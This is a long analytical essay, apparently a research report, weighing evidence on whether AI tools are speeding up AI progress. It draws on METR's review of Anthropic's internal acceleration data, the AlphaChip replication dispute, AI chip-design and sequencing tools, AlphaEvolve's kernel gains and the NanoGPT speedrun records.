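Reasoning models are a better explanation, and Epoch AI notes that the acceleration roughly coincides with their rise. Developers train them with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behavior that led to success. In Epoch AI's newer fit, the record has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

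The dates don't match perfectly here either, since OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, just after the end of the interval. But with so few records, one or two strong models can move the fitted date by months. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 132 in May 2024, five points above GPT-4 Turbo, and probably made the fitted date earlier. Reasoning models could still explain the break if the fitted date is off by a few months, while coding agents could explain it only if the date is off by about a year.

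Reinforcement learning could also explain why the faster rate might be temporary. Suppose it takes 1% of a developer's training compute, and that total training compute grows 5-fold a year while compute for reinforcement learning grows 25-fold. Reinforcement learning's share rises to 5% after one year and 25% after two. A third year would take it past 100%, so its compute has to start growing more slowly before then. *METR Time Horizons* predicts a return to slower progress in 2026 or 2027 for this reason. It also mentions Toby Ord's view that the main driver was more computation per answer, whose growth would also hit a limit.

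A temporary speed-up would still leave a permanent gain. If models' time horizons doubled every 3.5 months instead of every 7 for two years, they would end up about ten times longer than under the old trend. They would stay about ten times above that trend even if growth then returned to its old rate.

Larger budgets are harder to rule out as a cause of faster progress. Total training compute has grown at a fairly steady rate since 2020, so it doesn't explain an acceleration by itself. Spending on experiments, researchers and reinforcement learning tasks may have risen faster, but companies publish little about it.

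The timing argument only concerns what started the faster rate. AI tools may have helped sustain it since. Suppose reinforcement learning added 7 points to the ECI's growth in 2025 but only 3 in 2026, and AI tools added the other 4. The record would keep rising at the same pace, so no break test would detect a change. AI would be sustaining the trend rather than raising it. The lack of a slowdown so far fits this account, but it would also fit if the gains from reinforcement learning haven't yet shrunk.

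### A later break at Anthropic

The evidence that AI contributed is better for a second, more recent speed-up. From mid-August to late October 2026, METR examined internal data at Anthropic and interviewed staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) presents the results, which rely partly on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI.

Anthropic's models gained about 15 AECI points a year before October 2025 and about 29 since, according to Globaia's account of the report. The ratio is 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, although it would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

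Unlike the 2024 break, this one came after capable coding agents appeared. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025. So even for this break, the start is weaker evidence of AI's effect than the later acceleration.

The estimated speed-up depends on which models are included, and fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times when METR added other companies' models to the trend. Globaia describes two explanations from METR. If Anthropic was behind the frontier in 2025, part of its fast growth was catching up, and 1.4 is closer to the truth. If other companies had tuned their earlier models more closely to the benchmarks, those models' scores were too high, and 1.4 is too low.

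The same ambiguity had come up in the spring, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Using one of Anthropic's system cards (the technical reports that accompany its models), Todd calculated that the model represented about six months of progress on AECI in two months. Yet outside estimates put it on trend on the ECI. A reader of Todd's essay explained that both comparisons used the same scores. The technology writer Ramez Naam had converted Anthropic's figures to Epoch AI's scale to plot Mythos Preview beside models from OpenAI and Google. The model was a large jump for Anthropic, though not unusual for the industry as a whole.

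Todd thought the most likely explanations were chance, catching up, or an unusually large training run. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use, which suggests that the model was about five times as large. Later models make chance less likely, but a large training run remains a possible cause. Writers at the publication Scheme, as summarised by Globaia, note that a one-time jump fits METR's data as well as a feedback loop does. They estimate that the real speed-up was 1.2 to 1.5 times if the jump came from one bigger run.

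METR warned that growth during its baseline period, 2023 to 2025, may have been unusually low, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It also warned that the index covers easily checked tasks and so may exaggerate the real improvement.

Outsiders can't settle these points because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's team had some disagreements about the evidence. The 80% figure is therefore a judgement by well-informed people that outsiders can't reproduce.

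### Anthropic's twofold threshold

Anthropic's system cards apply a stricter test, which is whether AI has caused a sustained doubling of the rate of progress. The slope of AECI can show whether the rate has doubled, but one strong model isn't enough evidence that the faster rate will last. Showing that AI caused the doubling requires other evidence, such as how researchers use the models and how much their output depends on them.

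Claude Mythos Preview shows why the slope alone isn't enough. Six months of progress in two months is three times the earlier pace, well above the threshold. But in an informal survey, Anthropic's researchers reported an average fourfold gain in productivity from AI, and Anthropic estimated that even a gain that large would raise the overall rate of progress by less than a factor of two. On that estimate, AI's help could not account for the threefold pace.

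By September 2026 the estimates were closer to the threshold. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the Opus 5.5 card put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. The card for a later model, Haiku 5.5, put it at 1.7 times. METR's estimate of 1.9 times was higher than the Haiku figure mainly because METR included newer, unreleased models.

These three figures describe the total speed-up, only part of which comes from AI. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, combined METR's twofold estimate with its 80% share for AI and concluded that AI alone was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times. That is below the threshold of two, but METR's range for the total is 1.3 to 3, so AI's contribution could be above or below two.

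People who have studied the question closely disagree about whether Anthropic has already crossed such a threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks it has, based on her reading of METR's report and Anthropic's policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold. METR also concluded that the public August version of the risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

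An earlier review by METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February report for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's November conclusions but wrote that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research. In his full reply, which ETV Bharat printed in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised a report with the company's own analysis.

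### Naam's case for a steady trend

Naam argued in September 2026 that the data showed no sign of an intelligence explosion. The ECI was still rising at its post-2024 rate, and he read results on real research tasks at OpenAI as flat. The same month, Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, also described the progress of the last few years as "rapid but largely steady". They mention that GPT-6 still failed some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

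His argument is strong against the claim that AI has already made public progress explosive, but weaker against a more modest speed-up inside the companies. Public indices cover released models, while the newest models that METR studied were still internal. According to thezvi, one could read Anthropic's public models alone as showing a single step at Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate of progress, but the internal models rule this out.

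The research tasks are also a poor test of how much AI helps researchers, because they measure what a model can finish by itself. Anthropic's staff told METR that most of the acceleration came from such help. A model that fails a hard debugging task may still write the code for ten experiments while a researcher works on the bug. Scores could therefore stay flat while research sped up.

But neither reply shows that the whole industry has accelerated beyond its post-2024 rate. The internal evidence comes from one company, and the trend that includes other developers' models rises more slowly.

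### How small a speed-up the data could reveal

Estimates of algorithmic efficiency are much too imprecise to detect a modest effect. The fitted scaling laws give a halving time of 8 months. If AI made algorithms improve 1.2 times as fast, the halving time would fall to 6.7 months, and the yearly gain in efficiency would rise from 2.8-fold to 3.5-fold. But 6.7 months is well inside both versions of the published interval, 4.5 to 14.3 months and 2 to 22 months.

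To detect the change, a researcher would need an estimate from before AI tools and one from after that differ by more than their combined error. If both estimates are equally precise on a logarithmic scale, the margin of error on their difference is √2 times the margin on each, because variances add. To detect a 1.2-fold speed-up, each margin can be at most ln(1.2)/√2 ≈ 0.13. For a halving time of 8 months, that means an interval of about 7.0 to 9.1 months.

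| Speed-up | New halving time | New yearly gain | Widest 95% interval around 8 months that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 6.7 months | 3.5 times | 7.0–9.1 months |
| 1.5 times | 5.3 months | 4.8 times | 6.0–10.7 months |
| 2 times | 4.0 months | 8.0 times | 4.9–13.1 months |

Even the narrower published interval is too wide to detect the speed-up in any row of the table. Two estimates with intervals that wide would narrowly fail to reveal a full doubling. Detecting a 1.2-fold speed-up would require intervals about 4.5 times narrower, and therefore roughly 20 times as much data if errors shrink with the square root of the sample size.

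The ECI gives a more precise test, but still not a precise enough one. If its uncertainty were similar to that of the 2024 break, a measured speed-up of 1.2 times would have a 90% interval of about 0.8 to 1.9, which would be compatible with AI slightly slowing research or nearly doubling its pace.

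## AI in the design and manufacture of chips

Aggregate trends are too noisy to reveal a modest effect of AI, but records of individual chips can show which tool did which work, what it replaced, and sometimes whether the result reached customers.

### From architecture to finished silicon

Chip design often takes months or years and thousands of engineers, according to Software Engineering Daily's *Chip Design in the AI Era with Thomas Andersen* (2025). Companies publish few schedules, so the durations below are rough estimates for a large, advanced chip. The stages overlap.

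| Stage | What happens | Rough duration | Where AI tools help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Engineers choose the processing units, memory and connections | 6–12 months | Predicting the performance of candidate designs |
| Logic design and verification | They describe the circuits in code and test that the code is correct | 12–18 months | Writing code and tests, finding bugs |
| Physical design | Software turns the code into logic gates, positions them and wires them up | 3–12 months | Placing blocks, tuning the design software |
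| Mask-making | The manufacturer prepares the patterns that it will print on silicon | Weeks | Correcting the patterns for optical distortion |
| Fabrication | The factory builds up the chip in layers | 3–5 months | Spotting defects, adjusting machines |
| Packaging and testing | Engineers assemble the first chips and fix problems | 3–12 months | Analysing test results |

Estimates for single stages vary a lot. The blogger haran2001 estimates in *Cognitive Agents for the Next Era of Silicon* that physical design takes three to five months, or nearly 60% of design time. These figures imply that a whole design takes five to eight months, which is too short for a large AI chip.

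AI tools spread first where a computer can score the result. Tom's Hardware describes their adoption in narrow parts of chipmaking that have well-structured problems and reliable ways to evaluate a solution. One of these parts, positioning circuit blocks, is the subject of the best-documented and most disputed case.

### Google's floorplanning program

A chip contains large ready-made blocks called macros, such as memory arrays, and millions of small logic gates called standard cells. Engineers must decide where the macros go before software can place the cells and route the wires. A bad arrangement makes the wires longer, so the chip uses more power and runs slower. There are far too many arrangements to try them all.

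In 2021, Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google published a method for this problem in the journal *Nature*. Google later named it AlphaChip. It uses reinforcement learning, and works as follows:

1. The program divides the chip area into a grid and groups the standard cells into clusters.
2. A neural network places the macros one at a time, each on a grid cell.
3. A conventional algorithm then positions the clusters around them.
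4. The program calculates a cost for the finished layout, and training makes the network more likely to repeat choices that led to a low cost.

A full evaluation of each layout would take too long, so the program uses a substitute, the proxy cost:

proxy cost = wirelength + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion.

The network first trained on 20 other blocks for 48 hours. The paper reported that the network could then lay out a new block in under six hours, with results "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics". The paper compared the network with human engineers, an academic program called RePlAce, and simulated annealing, an older method that makes random changes and gradually stops accepting ones that worsen the layout. Inquirer's *Google faces internal battle over AI research on speeding chip design* points out that the paper did not specify who the human expert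 was.

Even if the reported gains are accurate, they are modest. In total across the five blocks in the paper's main comparison, AlphaChip's layouts used about 4% less power and 3% less area than the human ones, and one block accounted for most of both savings. If a 4% gain translated fully into performance per dollar, it would equal less than two months of progress at 32% a year.

Google has used AlphaChip's layouts in several of its chips. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024), a paper by AlphaChip's developers, lists 10 of them in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p and 25 in Trillium, the next generation. Google's Axion processor has another seven. The paper also reports a blind internal test from May 2020, in which AlphaChip beat one commercial program 13 to 4 and another 15 to 1, with a few ties. The developers have not published the details because the vendors' licences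 forbid public comparisons.

### The failed replications and Google's replies

The first challenge came from a group of Google employees, who claimed in a 2022 manuscript, *Stronger Baselines*, that well-implemented simulated annealing beat the new method. Google declined to publish the manuscript after an internal committee found that the experiments did not support the conclusions. Google also dismissed one of the critics, who sued, and the two sides settled in 2024.

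In 2023, Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California San Diego tested Google's released code for AlphaChip in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*. They compared it with simulated annealing, RePlAce, human experts and a commercial program from Cadence, one of the main vendors of chip-design software. AlphaChip did not outperform the existing methods.

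Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher at Cadence's competitor Synopsys, combined this study with *Stronger Baselines* in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (Markov, 2024), which contains no new experiments. He concluded that Google had left out critical steps of the method and most of the inputs needed to reproduce it.

Goldie and colleagues replied that the San Diego group had not run their method properly. They said the group had skipped the practice phase, and compared this to testing a Go program that had never seen a game of Go. By their account, the group had also used 26 parallel processes to collect experience instead of 512, stopped training too early, and tested the method on circuits designed for old manufacturing processes. They also objected that Markov had not disclosed that he co-wrote *Stronger Baselines*.

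These were reasonable objections to the 2023 study, and the group reran its experiments to address them. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023; revised version accepted by a journal in December 2025) starts from the network that Google had trained on 20 TPU blocks. The group doubled the recommended amount of training, used 256 collection processes and added circuits for a 7-nanometre process.

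One study compared final layouts of three circuits in three manufacturing processes, nine cases in all. A commercial program produced the shortest wires in eight of them. Simulated annealing produced shorter wires than AlphaChip in seven cases, though AlphaChip did better on one measure of timing in six. Human experts generally did better on the two larger circuits. For one circuit, AlphaChip used about 24 times as much computation as annealing and 8,000 times as much as the commercial program, counting a GPU as ten ordinary processors.

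The proxy cost helps to explain these results. On one of the 7-nanometre circuits, AlphaChip's layout had a much better proxy cost than the human one, 0.908 against 1.186. But after routing, the human layout had 27% less wire and used slightly less power. Among 30 good AlphaChip layouts of another circuit, the proxy cost was almost unrelated to timing and only weakly related to power. AlphaChip may therefore have been good at reducing the proxy cost without making the chip much better.

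The group probably did not run the program badly, because on the only modern test circuit that Google has released, they achieved a proxy cost of 0.761, better than Google's published 0.787. Annealing did better still, at 0.750. They did confirm one benefit of practice. On a circuit with 532 macros, the program succeeded only with practice, although annealing was still slightly better.

### Where the dispute stands in 2026

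Neither side has changed its position. *Nature* investigated the paper and upheld it in 2024, with an addendum describing the method in more detail. The Association for Computing Machinery, which published Markov's article, has attached a notice that it is investigating the article's content and disclosures. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no successful published replication by outsiders.

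Most of the participants have an interest in the outcome. Goldie and Mirhoseini have founded a company based on AlphaChip's ideas, Markov's employer sells competing software, and Kahng helped develop RePlAce. But most of the San Diego group's test circuits and scripts are public, and other researchers have reproduced its annealing results, while Google's best evidence is private.

Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* credits the program with starting a new line of research. But Cheng and colleagues found that most of the follow-up papers use old contest circuits and don't report the quality of the final chip. Communications of the ACM quotes another critic, Patrick Madden, who argues that if AlphaChip works, Google could prove it by running the public benchmarks. That seems right, since Google would not have to reveal any of its own designs.

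The public evidence therefore supports the claim that AI contributed to shipped chips, but not the claim that those chips are better than they would have been with the best existing software. Which side of the dispute is right matters little for the pace of hardware progress, because the measured differences are small. In the nine San Diego cases, AlphaChip's designs ranged from using 2% less power than the commercial program's to using 8% more.

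### Other AI design and manufacturing tools

The table lists other prominent cases. The figures for commercial products are the vendors' claims.

| Tool | Claimed gain | Compared with | Outside check | In a shipped chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's PrefixRL (adders) | 25% less area at the same speed | Adder from a commercial design tool | None public | Yes |
| Nvidia's NVCell (standard cells) | Days instead of most of a year | About ten engineers | None public | Not disclosed |
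| Synopsys' DSO.ai | 5% smaller chip in one project | Customer's design without it | Customer's statement | Yes, according to Synopsys |
| Cadence's Cerebrus | Up to 20% better power, speed and area | Cadence's tools without it | None public | Yes, according to Cadence |
| Nvidia's cuLitho (masks) | 40 times faster calculation | The same work on ordinary processors | Customer's statement | TSMC announced production use in 2024 |
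| Agent-designed processor, 2026 | Complete design from a 219-word description | Laptop processor from about 2011 | Simulation only | No |

PrefixRL arranges the logic inside adders, the circuits that add two numbers. Nvidia reports that its H100 generation contains nearly 13,000 AI-designed arithmetic circuits. This is a real contribution to one of the most important AI chips, but probably a tiny one. Even if each circuit had 10,000 transistors, which is generous for an adder, all of them together would make up 0.16% of the H100's 80 billion. Making them 25% smaller would save about 0.05% of the chip. (Google's AlphaEvolve has also proposed a simplification to a TPU arithmetic circuit.)

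NVCell, Nvidia's program for drawing standard cells, mainly saves time. When a factory introduces a new process, engineers must redraw thousands of these cells. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, said in 2022 that NVCell, running on a couple of GPUs, could redraw 92% of them without errors in a few days.

DSO.ai and Cerebrus use reinforcement learning to decide which settings of existing design software to try next. These settings have far too many combinations for an engineer to try. In Semiconductor Engineering's *The Limits Of AI’s Role In EDA Tools*, a Synopsys manager says the purpose of such tools is to search these very large design spaces. Errors are less dangerous here because the conventional software still produces and checks the layout.

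This use differs from AlphaChip's, which replaces a core algorithm. Thomas Andersen, who leads AI work at Synopsys, said in Semiconductor Engineering's *AI's Potential And Limitations In Chip Design* in April 2026 that attempts to find better core algorithms with reinforcement learning had not "really panned out". He isn't neutral, because Synopsys sells the conventional algorithms, but it also sells reinforcement learning products.

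The vendors' "up to" figures describe their best cases, not averages. Measuring an average gain would require running the same designs with and without the tool, using equal amounts of engineers' time and computation. The licence terms that keep Google's blind test private also discourage outsiders from publishing such comparisons.

In manufacturing, the main design-related use of AI is in lithography, where a machine shines light through or off a mask to print a pattern on silicon. The light blurs such small features, so software distorts the mask in advance to make the printed shapes correct. Nvidia claims that its cuLitho software cuts the time for one mask from two weeks to a night. Most of this 40-fold gain comes from moving the calculation to GPUs, which is a hardware improvement. Nvidia credits generative AI with a further twofold speedup.

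Factories also use neural networks to find defects in images of wafers. This can lower chip prices more directly. If better inspection raises the share of working chips from 80% to 84%, each working chip costs about 5% less to make, with no change to the design.

### Language models that write and verify circuits

Language models entered chip design as assistants. Nvidia's ChipNeMo, introduced in 2023, answers engineers' questions, writes short scripts and summarises bug reports. AMD's *How Agentic AI Is Reshaping Chip Design* (2026) describes a shift from help with single tasks to agents that handle connected steps. Synopsys' *Generative and Agentic AI in Chip Design Explained* predicts that within one to two years customers will rent specialised agents for layout, verification and analog circuits. AMD and Synopsys are describing where they want the technology to go, and neither piece reports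 measured gains.

The most complete public demonstration is the processor in the last row of the table, which *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips* summarises. A startup's agent system designed this 1.48-gigahertz processor without human help. The comparison with a low-end chip from about 2011 shows how far this is from designing a modern GPU. The startup only simulated the design, so it is also unclear how well it would work in silicon.

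Verification may be a better target for AI than design, because a serious bug discovered in the first chips requires expensive new masks and another few months of fabrication. In a 2024 industry survey for Siemens, only about one in seven projects had a working chip on the first attempt. An agent that found one more serious bug before fabrication could save more time than one that wrote all the code.

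In mid-2025, Nvidia researchers gave language models 783 problems in hardware design and verification. The best model solved 34% of the code-writing problems on its first attempt, and the models did particularly badly at reusing existing designs and verifying circuits. Models have improved greatly since then, so these results are a poor guide to what they can do now. In Semiconductor Engineering's April 2026 discussion, participants including engineers from Intel, AMD, Nvidia and Microsoft still expected humans to stay involved for the foreseeable future.

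### When faster design makes chips cheaper

Many of these tools save engineers' time. Data Center Dynamics reports Google's claim that AlphaChip saves thousands of hours of human effort for each TPU generation. Saving time doesn't by itself give a buyer more computation per dollar, but it could do so in three ways.

The company could use the time saved to improve the design. If a layout takes a day instead of a month, engineers can try 20 layouts and keep the best. That layout may be only a few percent better than the one they would otherwise have used.

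AI tools could also let a chip company release chips more often. Suppose each generation takes two years and delivers 1.8 times the performance per dollar of the last, about what the GB200 achieved over the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. Performance per dollar then grows by 34% a year. If AI tools shorten the cycle to 21 months with the same improvement per generation, it grows by 40% a year. But if most of the improvement comes from a new manufacturing process that arrives every two years, earlier chips will bring smaller improvements, and the yearly rate will hardly change. The time saved must also come from the stage that holds up the rest, so finishing the layout a month early won't bring the release forward if verification is still running.

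AI could also make chips cheaper to design, though this would have little effect on the price of a chip that sells in large numbers. A design cost of $500 million spread over a million chips is $500 each, or 1.7% of a price of $30,000, so halving it would save less than 1%. For a specialised chip with 10,000 buyers, a $50 million design cost is $5,000 each. Cheaper design could therefore matter most by making it worthwhile to build specialised chips that nobody builds today.

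A smaller chip costs less to make, but the price buyers pay may barely change. Components make up roughly a quarter of the price of AI chips, and processor silicon is only part of that. If silicon were half of the component cost and the seller passed on the saving, a 5% smaller chip would lower the price by about 0.6%.

### Years from tape-out to the price series

Chan and colleagues note that a better AI system can start helping with research almost immediately, while hardware improvements typically wait years for manufacturing and construction. Google's chips illustrate the delay. The second column gives the dates when, according to Goldie and colleagues, AlphaChip's layouts "taped out", meaning that Google finished the design and sent it for manufacture.

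| Chip | Tape-out | Announced for cloud customers | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v5e | August 2020 | August 2023 | 36 months |
| TPU v5p | September 2021 | December 2023 | 27 months |
| Trillium | October 2022 | May 2024 | 19 months |

Besides manufacturing time, the last column may include a period when Google used the chips internally before announcing them, but it leaves out the design work before tape-out. A tool that changes the architecture rather than the layout would take at least another year to reach customers.

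Chips go on sale two to three years after the AI tools used to develop them become available. Buyers switch to a new chip gradually, so its sales take perhaps another year to grow enough to affect a spending-weighted price series. Chips that benefit from the language-model agents of 2026 should therefore start to affect average prices around 2029.

The price data up to 2025 therefore provide almost no evidence about today's agents. They mostly reflect tools that engineers were using by about 2022, such as AlphaChip, PrefixRL and the early versions of DSO.ai. These tools improve small parts of a chip by a few percent, so it is unsurprising that the data show no clear acceleration.

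Manufacturing tools are an exception, because better defect inspection can raise the output of chips already in production and so lower their cost within months. A sudden improvement soon after a new AI tool appears could plausibly come from manufacturing, but not from a new chip design.

### Neural networks in DNA sequencing

DNA sequencing shows how hard it can be to tell when AI began to contribute materially to a technology, and so where the technology's baseline should end. Sequencing machines record raw signals, which software called a base-caller turns into the letters A, C, G and T.

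The machines of Oxford Nanopore, a British company, pull a strand of DNA through a tiny pore and measure an electric current. Several neighbouring letters affect the current at once, which makes the signal hard to decode. The first programs for decoding it, called base-callers, used a statistical method, the hidden Markov model. From 2016, the company and academic groups replaced this method with neural networks.

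Laboratories can store the raw signals from DNA sequencing, so researchers can isolate the software's contribution by running old and new base-callers on the same recording. The biologists Ryan Wick, Louise Judd and Kathryn Holt did this in 2019 and found that a larger neural network read the signals more accurately but more slowly. Nobody outside the chip companies can make such a clean comparison for chips.

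DNA sequencers made by Pacific Biosciences offer a related case. They read the same piece of DNA several times and combine the results. Google's neural network for combining them, DeepConsensus, produced 27% more reads with at least 99.9% accuracy than the standard software did from the same data. At a fixed cost per run, each such read costs 21% less. Pacific Biosciences built DeepConsensus into the Revio, a sequencer it announced in 2022. The figures come from the developers, but they are much closer to measuring what buyers pay for than most claims about chip-design tools are.

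Neural networks significantly improved these two kinds of sequencing, but they hardly affected the best-known cost data. Farmer and Lafond's sequencing series ends before 2016, and the later figures from the US National Human Genome Research Institute mostly reflect Illumina machines, which have relied mainly on image analysis and conventional statistics.

A baseline for Pacific Biosciences' technology could already include gains from AI. Suppose that the number of accurate reads per dollar tripled over three years, and that the neural network contributed a factor of 1.27. The number would have grown by 44% a year, but by only 33% without the network. An analyst who took 44% as the rate before AI, and found the same rate later, would conclude that AI had added nothing, even if it was still adding 11 percentage points.

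A base-calling network in DNA sequencing is part of the product and does no research, so the gain from it doesn't come from researchers working faster. The same is true of neural networks inside processors. Architecture 2.0's *A Map of AI-for-Architecture Work* (2026) traces both learned mechanisms in chips and learned models of chip designs back decades. But a price series doesn't show whether a gain came from a network that improves the product or from one that helps its designers.

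The baseline for AI chips is less affected by AI than the baseline for long-read sequencing, because AI's known contributions to chips are small and recent. It is still affected somewhat, since the H100, a common starting point for measuring later progress, already contains thousands of circuits that an AI system designed.

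## Algorithms and training code improved by AI

A new chip takes years to reach buyers, but a company can add a better algorithm to its training code within days. So if AI tools already speed up progress, the effect should show up in software first. Software also allows cleaner comparisons, because anyone with the old and new code can time both on the same computer.

### How a search system finds an algorithm

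Many of the documented discoveries come from systems that generate large numbers of candidate programs and score each one automatically. A prominent example is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes its steps:

1. An engineer writes instructions, a working starting program, and a scorer, which tests each candidate and gives it a number such as its running time.
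2. The system takes earlier programs from a database and puts them in a prompt for a language model.
3. The language model proposes changes to the code.
4. The system compiles and runs the new programs. The scorer rejects the incorrect ones and ranks the rest.
5. The best programs go into the database, and the system returns to step 2.

AlphaEvolve keeps its best program along with other good programs that differ in length or complexity, because a system that kept only the best one would soon be stuck making small variations on it. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), AlphaEvolve mostly evolves programs that search for solutions, rather than programs that produce them directly. Calling the language model takes a lot of compute, but a search program it has written can run for a long time using little.

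The method only works where results can be scored cheaply and reliably. Timing a short piece of code takes seconds, so the system can try thousands of versions. But testing whether a new training method helps a frontier model may take millions of dollars of computation.

### Matrix multiplication and sorting

Multiplying two 4×4 matrices in the ordinary way takes 64 multiplications of single numbers. In 1969, the mathematician Volker Strassen found a method that needs only 49.

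AlphaTensor, which DeepMind published in 2022, used reinforcement learning instead of a language model. It treated the search for a matrix multiplication method as a game that rewarded using fewer multiplications. For 4×4 matrices, it reduced Strassen's 49 multiplications to 47, but only in binary arithmetic, where every number is 0 or 1. For 5×5 matrices in the same arithmetic, it lowered the record from 98 to 96. Within a week, the mathematicians Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer reached 95 with a search method that used no neural network. In 2025, Moosbauer and Michael Poole reached 93 with a method that also works for ordinary numbers.

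AlphaDev, from 2023, built sorting routines one processor instruction at a time. DeepMind reported that these routines made sorting up to 70% faster for very short lists but only about 1.7% faster for lists of more than 250,000 items. Programmers added the routines to a standard C++ library. One of them sorts three numbers in 17 instructions instead of 18. Within two months, the programmer Cassio Neri published a shorter and faster routine for sorting three numbers.

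AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes this as the first improvement on Strassen's method in that setting. A month later, Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic published a version with the same count that doesn't need complex numbers. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve tried 54 matrix sizes, matched the best known result in 38 and improved on it in 14.

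Going from 49 multiplications to 48 saves 2%. Larger matrices can be split repeatedly into a 4×4 grid of blocks, and the saving compounds with each split, so multiplying two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns would take about 12% fewer multiplications. The improvement is mostly theoretical, because methods of this kind need extra additions and move more data, which usually takes more time on an AI chip than the multiplications they save.

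### From a faster kernel to a shorter training run

AlphaEvolve's more useful result was a faster kernel, a small program that carries out one operation on a chip. It found a better way to split large matrix multiplications into pieces. According to Google DeepMind, this sped up an important kernel in Gemini, Google's language model, by 23% and shortened Gemini's training by 1%. Alexander Novikov, one of the developers, gave VentureBeat the same figures. According to *Google's AlphaEvolve uses LLMs and evolutionary code to solve complex math*, the 23% is an average compared with rules that experts had designed. All these accounts rely on Google's own measurements.

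The 23% and 1% figures imply how much of the training time the kernel takes up. If its share is s and its running time falls by a fraction c, training time falls by s × c. Novikov described the 23% as a change in running time, so s is 0.01/0.23, or 4.3%. If the kernel's speed rose by 23% instead, its running time fell by 1 − 1/1.23, or 18.7%, and s is 5.3%. The share is about 5% in both cases, though it could be anywhere from 2% to 8% because Google rounded the 1%. Even if the kernel took no time, training would be only about 5% shorter.

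To compare the saving with the usual pace of progress, suppose that algorithms become three times as efficient every year, a middling estimate. A 1% shorter run is then worth

365 × ln(1/0.99) / ln(3) ≈ 3.3 days

of progress. At 2.5 times a year it would be worth four days, and at 6 times a year two days.

AlphaEvolve also found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovers 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. If all of that capacity went to training, it would equal a little over two days of progress. These savings are substantial for a company of Google's size, but together they amount to less than a week of progress. To double the pace of progress, AI would have to find a 1% gain about 109 times a year, or twice a week, in addition to what people find. Raising the pace by a tenth would take 11 such gains a year.

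Some of these gains also have low limits. Cunningham and colleagues note that a kernel running at 50% of the possible efficiency can improve by at most a factor of two. They expect "growth spurts" when AI speeds up one part of an algorithm, but the parts it doesn't improve then limit the total speedup.

Kernel gains are also easy to miss in the long-run data because they don't change the number of operations in a training run or a chip's peak speed.

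AlphaEvolve has since contributed to other technologies, including the DNA-sequencing network DeepConsensus. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve's improvements to the network cut errors in detecting genetic variants by 30%. In this case, AI was a research tool as well as part of the product.

### The contest to train GPT-2 faster

The NanoGPT speedrun is the best public record of people and AI systems improving the same code. Contestants compete to train a language model to a fixed loss on a collection of web text in the shortest time, using eight H100 chips. The model has 124 million parameters, the same as the smallest GPT-2. Contestants publish their code, so each record builds on the previous ones.

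Training in the NanoGPT speedrun took 45 minutes when the contest began in 2024 and about 3 minutes by January 2025 (*How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*). The record hardly changed until July, then fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds by October. By March 2026 it was 86 seconds, after 77 records by 36 contributors. METR (2026) classified all 77 records in April with help from an AI coding tool. The early records mostly used known techniques. Later ones more often used ideas that contributors had invented for the contest, which may be one reason progress slowed.

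Four of the 77 records list an AI system alongside a human contributor. According to Wang (2026), an AI system from the start-up Recursive set another record that June, cutting the time from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds.

| AI system | Record | Main change | Gain in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiverge | 32nd | Faster library calls in place of Python loops | about 1.2% |
| Locus | 60th | Two chip operations merged into one | about 0.9% |
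| Aster | 69th | More efficient memory access | probably 1.6% |
| Station | 72nd | Adjusted training schedule | not given |
| Recursive's system | June 2026 | not given | 3.0% |

The gains for Hiverge and Locus come from *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026). The figure for Aster comes from Wizwand's *Training Speed Optimization on NanoGPT Speedrun (record)*, which doesn't state the unit but gives similar numbers for Hiverge and Locus.

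The AI systems Hiverge, Locus and Aster together made training about 3.7% faster. All contributors combined made it about 2.1 times as fast between January 2025 and March 2026, so the three systems account for 5% of that progress on a logarithmic scale. The roughly 58 records set in this period each made training about 1.3% faster on average, and the three systems' records were about that size.

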